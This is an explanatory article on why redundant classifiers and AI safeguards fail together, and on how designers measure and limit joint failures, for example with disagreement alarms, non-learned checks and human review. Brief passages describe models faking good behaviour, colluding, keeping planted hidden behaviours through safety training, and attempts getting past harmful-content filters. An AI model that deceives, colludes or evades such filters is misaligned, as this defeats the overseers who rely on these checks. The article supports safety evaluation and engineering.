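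There is no comparable physical argument for two learned classifiers. Two classifiers that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would match the one-in-a-million figure if their failures were independent. Confirming that combined rate would take about three million labelled inputs, and no real examples exist for testing whether classifiers miss a nuclear attack.

### Layers of protection around language models

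A language model that declines a harmful request acts as its own safeguard. Many developers add an input filter, which screens the request before the model answers, and an output filter, which screens the answer before the user sees it. These layers are redundant if each can block a harmful exchange by itself.

Developers call this approach defence in depth. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind appealed to it when discussing misuse in a 2025 paper on technical safety, and that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. A developer can endorse using several layers without claiming that they fail independently, and can test the whole stack instead of multiplying the layers' individual failure rates.

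*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes input and output filters that Anthropic added to a model as safeguards alongside its own refusals. Anthropic trained the filters on synthetic text that language models had generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In tests with 10,000 synthetic attempts to obtain harmful answers, 86% succeeded when the model had only its own refusals, and 4.4% succeeded when the filters were added. The filters therefore reduced the number of successful attempts by about 95%. This result doesn't assume that the filters and the model fail independently, because the tests measured them together.

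The result depends on the test resembling real use. Both filters learned from the same written list, so a danger missing from the list could also be missing from both sets of training data. The test attempts were also synthetic, and people trying to get past a filter may choose inputs unlike any its developers tried.

A second classifier does not always add redundancy. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in 2026, describes a lightweight classifier that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. This saves computation and reduces false alarms, but the second classifier never examines the harmful exchanges that the first one misses. If the first misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 1% of those it receives, the pair misses about 2%. If both examined all traffic and their errors were independent, only one harmful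 exchange in 10,000 would get past both.

Dung and Mai examine an earlier stage, the techniques that developers use or propose to make a model behave safely. They ask which of seven failure modes apply to each of seven techniques. A failure mode is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

| Failure mode | Techniques affected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | 2 | 1 |
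| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| The model learns early on to fake good behaviour | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 |
| Narrow training on bad behaviour causes broad misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | 4 | 0 |
| The model generalises dangerously from its safety training | 6 | 0 |

Failure modes overlap most among the techniques that are easiest to adopt. Training on human feedback and training on AI feedback share five failure modes, and AI feedback adds only collusion. Training a strong model under a weaker supervisor has the same six. All three build on the same method of training a model on large amounts of text and then adjusting it.

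In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal signals. The only failure mode they share is dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai consider them promising to combine, though they say it is still an open question whether debate works in practice.

Dangerous generalisation, the most widely shared failure mode, is a problem of distribution shift. It affects six of the seven techniques, so combining several of them might give little extra protection in unfamiliar situations.

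This analysis consists of reasoned judgements, which Dung and Mai call highly exploratory. Some are uncertain even within the paper. For example, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Two techniques could also share a failure mode but rarely fail together, if each fails only occasionally under that condition.

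Some experimental evidence suggests that such techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a hidden behaviour from a model. The researchers had deliberately planted the behaviour, so the study shows that joint failure is possible but not how common it is.

Dung and Mai leave monitoring out of their analysis, so their conclusions do not apply directly to input and output filters. They consider monitoring a promising addition because it differs so much from training. Their analysis is relevant to the model's refusals, which these training techniques shape. A developer who has used three of these techniques should count the model's refusals as one layer, not three, because there is still only one model that either refuses or answers.

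## What can a designer do when independence cannot be assumed?

A designer can measure how often the classifiers fail together and use that rate in the safety argument instead of the product of their error rates. The designer can also reduce joint failures or limit their harm by choosing classifiers whose errors overlap little, treating disagreement between them as an alarm, adding a check that does not use machine learning, or running the system only in conditions where joint failure has been measured.

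### Choosing partners by joint failure

The two most accurate classifiers don't always make the safest pair. In this invented example, a hospital already uses classifier A and wants to add a second. It tests two candidates, B and C, on three kinds of shifted data, each with 10,000 X-rays of patients with pneumonia.

| Shifted data (invented figures) | A misses | B misses | C misses | A and B both miss | A and C both miss |
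|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | 400 | 300 | 600 | 240 | 60 |
| Older patients | 300 | 250 | 500 | 180 | 45 |
| Portable X-ray machine | 500 | 400 | 700 | 320 | 350 |

B misses fewer patients than C on every set, but A and B together miss 740 patients, while A and C together miss only 455. C is the worse partner for A only on portable X-rays. If the other two kinds of X-ray are equally common, B is the better choice only when portable X-rays make up more than 84% of the total. A hospital that tested only on portable X-rays would probably have chosen the wrong model.

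A designer can learn little from two models' accuracy about how often they will fail together. *FinGREAT* (2026) tests current language models on labelling 483 financial passages, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are equally accurate. The published overlap implies that each made 35 errors and that they shared 27. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to share two or three. Only two passages were mislabelled by all 44 models in the comparison, so some other model was right on at least 25 of the 27, though with so many models, some of those right answers may be luck.

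Adding a weaker checker can help catch more cases, but it can also raise more false alarms. In *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026), two automatic checkers looked for a particular behaviour in 720 replies. The stronger was wrong on 66 replies and the weaker on 197, but both were wrong on only 27, an error correlation of 0.097. Flagging a reply whenever either checker flagged it raised the share of cases caught from 71.6% to 88.0%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 25.3%. The labels in this test were also automatic, so the gain is provisional.

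Standard diversity scores are a poor substitute for counting joint failures. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested five of these scores on groups drawn from 30 language models. For groups of three, one score had a correlation of 0.991 with the average error rate, so choosing the most "diverse" group by that score would mostly select the least accurate one. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim found a modest but consistent tendency for groups that shared more errors to gain less from a majority vote.

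Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that error correlation can also rank pairs of classifiers in the wrong order when the pairs have different error rates. Suppose two classifiers each fail on 10% of inputs and fail together on 4%. Another two each fail on 2% and fail together on 1%. The second pair has a higher error correlation (0.49 compared with 0.33) but fails together only a quarter as often.

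A designer who compares many pairs of models should retest the pair with the fewest joint failures on fresh data, because its ranking is partly due to luck. Thirty models form 435 pairs. If every pair had a true rate of 10 joint failures per 10,000 inputs, the luckiest pair would probably show only two or three in a test of 10,000 inputs.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Labels for shifted data often arrive late or never, but a system can compare two classifiers' answers on every input. With only two possible labels, the earlier formula for joint failure can be rewritten as

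average error rate = joint failure rate + half the disagreement rate.

Suppose two classifiers have an average error rate of 4% and disagree on 4% of inputs, so both are wrong on 2%. A shift then raises their average error rate to 12%, but they still disagree on 4%. Their joint error has risen to 10%, and an alarm based on disagreement gives no warning. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Ma and Michailidis, 2026) builds on a bound that separates the change in disagreement from the change in joint error. A designer can estimate the first from unlabelled data, but needs labels from the new conditions to estimate the second.

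With more than two labels, disagreement also reveals inputs on which both classifiers are wrong but give different answers. It never reveals inputs on which they give the same wrong answer. Redundant safeguards gain little from flagging individual disagreements, because the system already acts when either safeguard raises an alarm. A change in how often they disagree is more useful, as a sign that conditions have changed.

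*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors such an alarm misses. A random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier rated the severity of 82,332 network-traffic records. Both were wrong on 13.4% of records, whereas 3.8% would have been expected if their errors were independent. The two methods are very different, but they used the same input features and training data.

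When the classifiers disagreed, the system chose the more severe rating. This eliminated 92.8% of the dangerous underestimates on those records. Of the 1,793 underestimates that remained, 90.6% were on records where the classifiers agreed. That percentage is high partly because the rule had already removed most of the underestimates where they disagreed. If the system had averaged the two classifiers' outputs instead, the published figures imply that about 41% of underestimates would have been on records where the classifiers agreed.

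Making a classifier more accurate can weaken the alarm. When McDonnell and colleagues enlarged the random forest and changed its input features, its accuracy rose by about half a percentage point, but disagreement fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of records and dangerous underestimates rose from 1.83% to 2.18%.

Disagreement between language models can reveal errors that a model's own uncertainty does not. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, fed one model's answer to a second and measured how improbable the answer was under the second model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this score was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% expected by chance.

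The score worked best when only the first model was wrong. For one pair with nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, the score fell to 42%, while the first model's own uncertainty reached 85%. Gorbett and Jana attribute such drops to failures the two models share. Their models had at most eight billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for today's leading systems.

In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), developers tried a second model only to save money, but its disagreement with the first on one item exposed a wrong translation they had already accepted. The paper treats disagreement as a reason to investigate rather than proof of an error, since two different answers can both be acceptable.

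Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, set an alarm threshold by measuring disagreement on many samples of familiar data. For each sample, they draw many versions of a network's last layer, find the version that disagrees most with the network's usual answers, and record its disagreement rate. In use, the alarm sounds if a new batch's rate is higher than, say, 95% of the recorded rates. If nothing has changed, about one batch in 20 causes a false alarm, or about 18 a year with daily batches. Every version shares the network's earlier layers, so a fault in those layers could mislead all of them without raising disagreement.

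### Different sensors and separately gathered data

Different physical sensors and separately gathered training data seem to reduce shared errors more than a new architecture does, but they don't remove every shared cause of failure.

| What differs | What the classifiers may still share |
|---|---|
| Sensors, such as a camera and a radar unit | Training labels, weather that affects both, and events missing from both sets of recordings |
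| Hospitals that supplied the training data | Labelling rules, scanner models and pretraining data |
| Companies that built the models | Public training text and common training methods |

Shared labels can undo much of the benefit of different sensors. Suppose one classifier uses X-rays and another uses ultrasound, but both learn from the diagnoses in patients' notes. If doctors often record early pneumonia as bronchitis, both classifiers learn the same mistake. Rare events, such as the overturned lorry in the earlier example, cause a similar problem.

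A designer who already uses two different models may gain little by getting them from different companies. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using different models reduced this overlap, but choosing them from different companies did not clearly reduce it further.

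When McDonnell and colleagues replaced one of the two classifiers with a support vector machine, safety improved on the network records but not on hospital readmissions, where its answers converged with those of the other classifier. A designer therefore has to count joint failures again after any such change. Two sensors have to record the same events at the same time, since separate test drives can't show which events both would miss.

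### A check that is not learned

A check that is not learned shares no training data with a classifier. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems, a complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple, verified controller as a backup. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the system approaches an unsafe state.

Perception Simplex applies this idea to self-driving cars. A learned system drives, while a separate program finds obstacles from the geometry of lidar points. The program provably detects any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. With invented values of 0.01 for *k* and 0.2 metres for *b*, it would detect a half-metre obstacle from 30 metres away. The car must drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. If the learned system misses a critical obstacle,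 the program brings the car to a full stop.

The program has no information about lanes, so it also stops for obstacles beside the car's path. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets it use the learned system's lane detection to avoid some of these stops. The safety proof holds only if neither lane detection nor the learned obstacle detector depends on the other, directly or indirectly. The program can't use anything upstream of the obstacle detector, such as a preprocessing step, because one fault there could disable both the detector and the program that checks it. It also can't use downstream functions, because that would create a feedback loop that the proof doesn't cover.

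They made the learned system miss an obstacle and ran each design ten times in a simulator. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned system alone crashed every time, and the two Simplex designs never did. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the original design finished only one run in ten, the extension finished seven, and the learned system alone finished all ten.

The proof requires independence in the flow of information, not statistical independence. Lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor data, and in the test car both came from one end-to-end network. A distribution shift could make both wrong at once, and the guarantee does not cover that case. Bansal and colleagues describe the extension's added risk there as marginal, but their formula allows a large increase. Suppose both functions have failed, the lane fault leads to an unsafe action with probability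 20%, and the unchecked obstacle fault does so with probability 90%. Suppose also that the lane fault corrupts the check with probability 50%. The total risk of an unsafe action is then 92% without a check, 20% with the original design and 56% with the extension.

The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car. Because the learned system and its check use the same lidar, a sensor fault could affect both. Many other safeguards have no equivalent check, because no simple geometric rule can identify pneumonia or a harmful request.

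### Limiting the claim and the operating conditions

In a safety argument, a designer should claim only as much benefit from redundancy as testing supports. If two classifiers each fail on 0.4% of inputs and nobody has measured their overlap, they could fail together on as many as 0.4%, so the designer should claim no benefit from the second. Suppose both then fail on 12 of 20,000 suitable test inputs. At 95% confidence, the joint failure rate is below about 0.1%, a quarter of the rate for one classifier. Multiplying the two individual rates, which assumes independence, would have given 0.0016%, about 60 times lower.

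Measuring how often pairs of classifiers fail together also puts an upper limit on how often larger groups do. If two of three classifiers fail together on at most 0.1% of inputs, all three can't fail together more often than that. Bhardwaj and colleagues generalise this reasoning. They measure how often components succeed separately and together, allow for sampling error, and calculate the worst outcome consistent with the measurements.

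For a four-stage pipeline in which every stage must succeed, the method's guaranteed success rate rose from 24.6% to 41.2% when the number of measurements increased from ten to fourteen. If only each stage's own success rate is known, the guarantee is zero when those rates average less than 75%. The paper advises against filling the gaps with a fitted model of dependence, because if the model is wrong, more data only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A beta-factor model fitted to pairs carries a similar risk.

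The measured limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. A hospital could list the scanners and patient groups it has tested and rely on redundancy only for those. BMW similarly restricts its traffic-jam system. If a new scanner arrives, a radiologist could read its X-rays until the hospital has measured joint failure on them.

Limits on operating conditions are harder to enforce when nobody can identify those conditions directly. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, note that measures of change in the input data are only weakly related to loss of performance. In their example, a music service records less activity, either because customers use it less or because a database fault replaces activity counts with zeros. A method that assumes the customers have changed estimated a model's F1 score, a measure from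 0 to 1 that combines misses and false alarms, with an error of 0.01 when they had changed and 0.16 when the database was at fault. For the database fault, assuming no loss of performance gave a smaller error of 0.09.

Leest and colleagues therefore identify what changed and reproduce that change in older, labelled data. A designer could count joint failures on the same data, but the count would be misleading if the reproduced change were the wrong one.

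### Handing cases to a person

When an alarm sounds or conditions move outside the tested range, the system can hand the case to a person. People and networks made fairly different mistakes in the 2020 image experiments, so a person may catch errors that a second network would miss, but only in the cases that the system hands over.

McDonnell and colleagues sent analysts the 5,590 records (6.79% of the total) that both classifiers rated normal but with some uncertainty. Assuming the analysts made no mistakes, their reviews reduced dangerous underestimates from 2.18% to 1.70%, preventing one for about every 14 reviews. The whole system had far fewer underestimates than simple averaging (1.70% compared with 4.80%), but its exact accuracy was lower (73.6% compared with 80.8%) because choosing the more severe rating exaggerated many minor cases.

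Choosing cases for review more carefully still leaves many errors unseen. In *B-CARE* (2026), two methods each picked the 20% of a classifier's answers that seemed most likely to be wrong. Together, their selections contained an average of 55.5% of the errors. Accepting an answer only when different kinds of checker agree can also leave a lot of work for people. In *Theoria* (2026), this rule raised precision to 95–96% but covered only 42–47% of the problems.

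False alarms are an especially big problem when real danger is rare. If 10 out of 10,000 exchanges were dangerous, the stronger of the two checkers in *Exposure is not manifestation* would catch about seven on its own and raise 40 false alarms. Flagging every exchange that either checker flags would catch about nine but raise more than 2,500 false alarms. Even a signal that separates failures from successes well can raise too many alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), warnings for a robot-control model averaged between 3.3 and 6.1 per run under normal conditions.

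When both classifiers confidently give the same wrong answer, an alarm based on disagreement or uncertainty will not flag the case for human review. Reviewing a random sample of the cases where they agree would reveal some of these failures. If the failures make up 0.1% of those cases, 3,000 reviews should find about three. The reviews would prevent few accidents directly, but they would give the designer new labelled data for updating the joint failure count.
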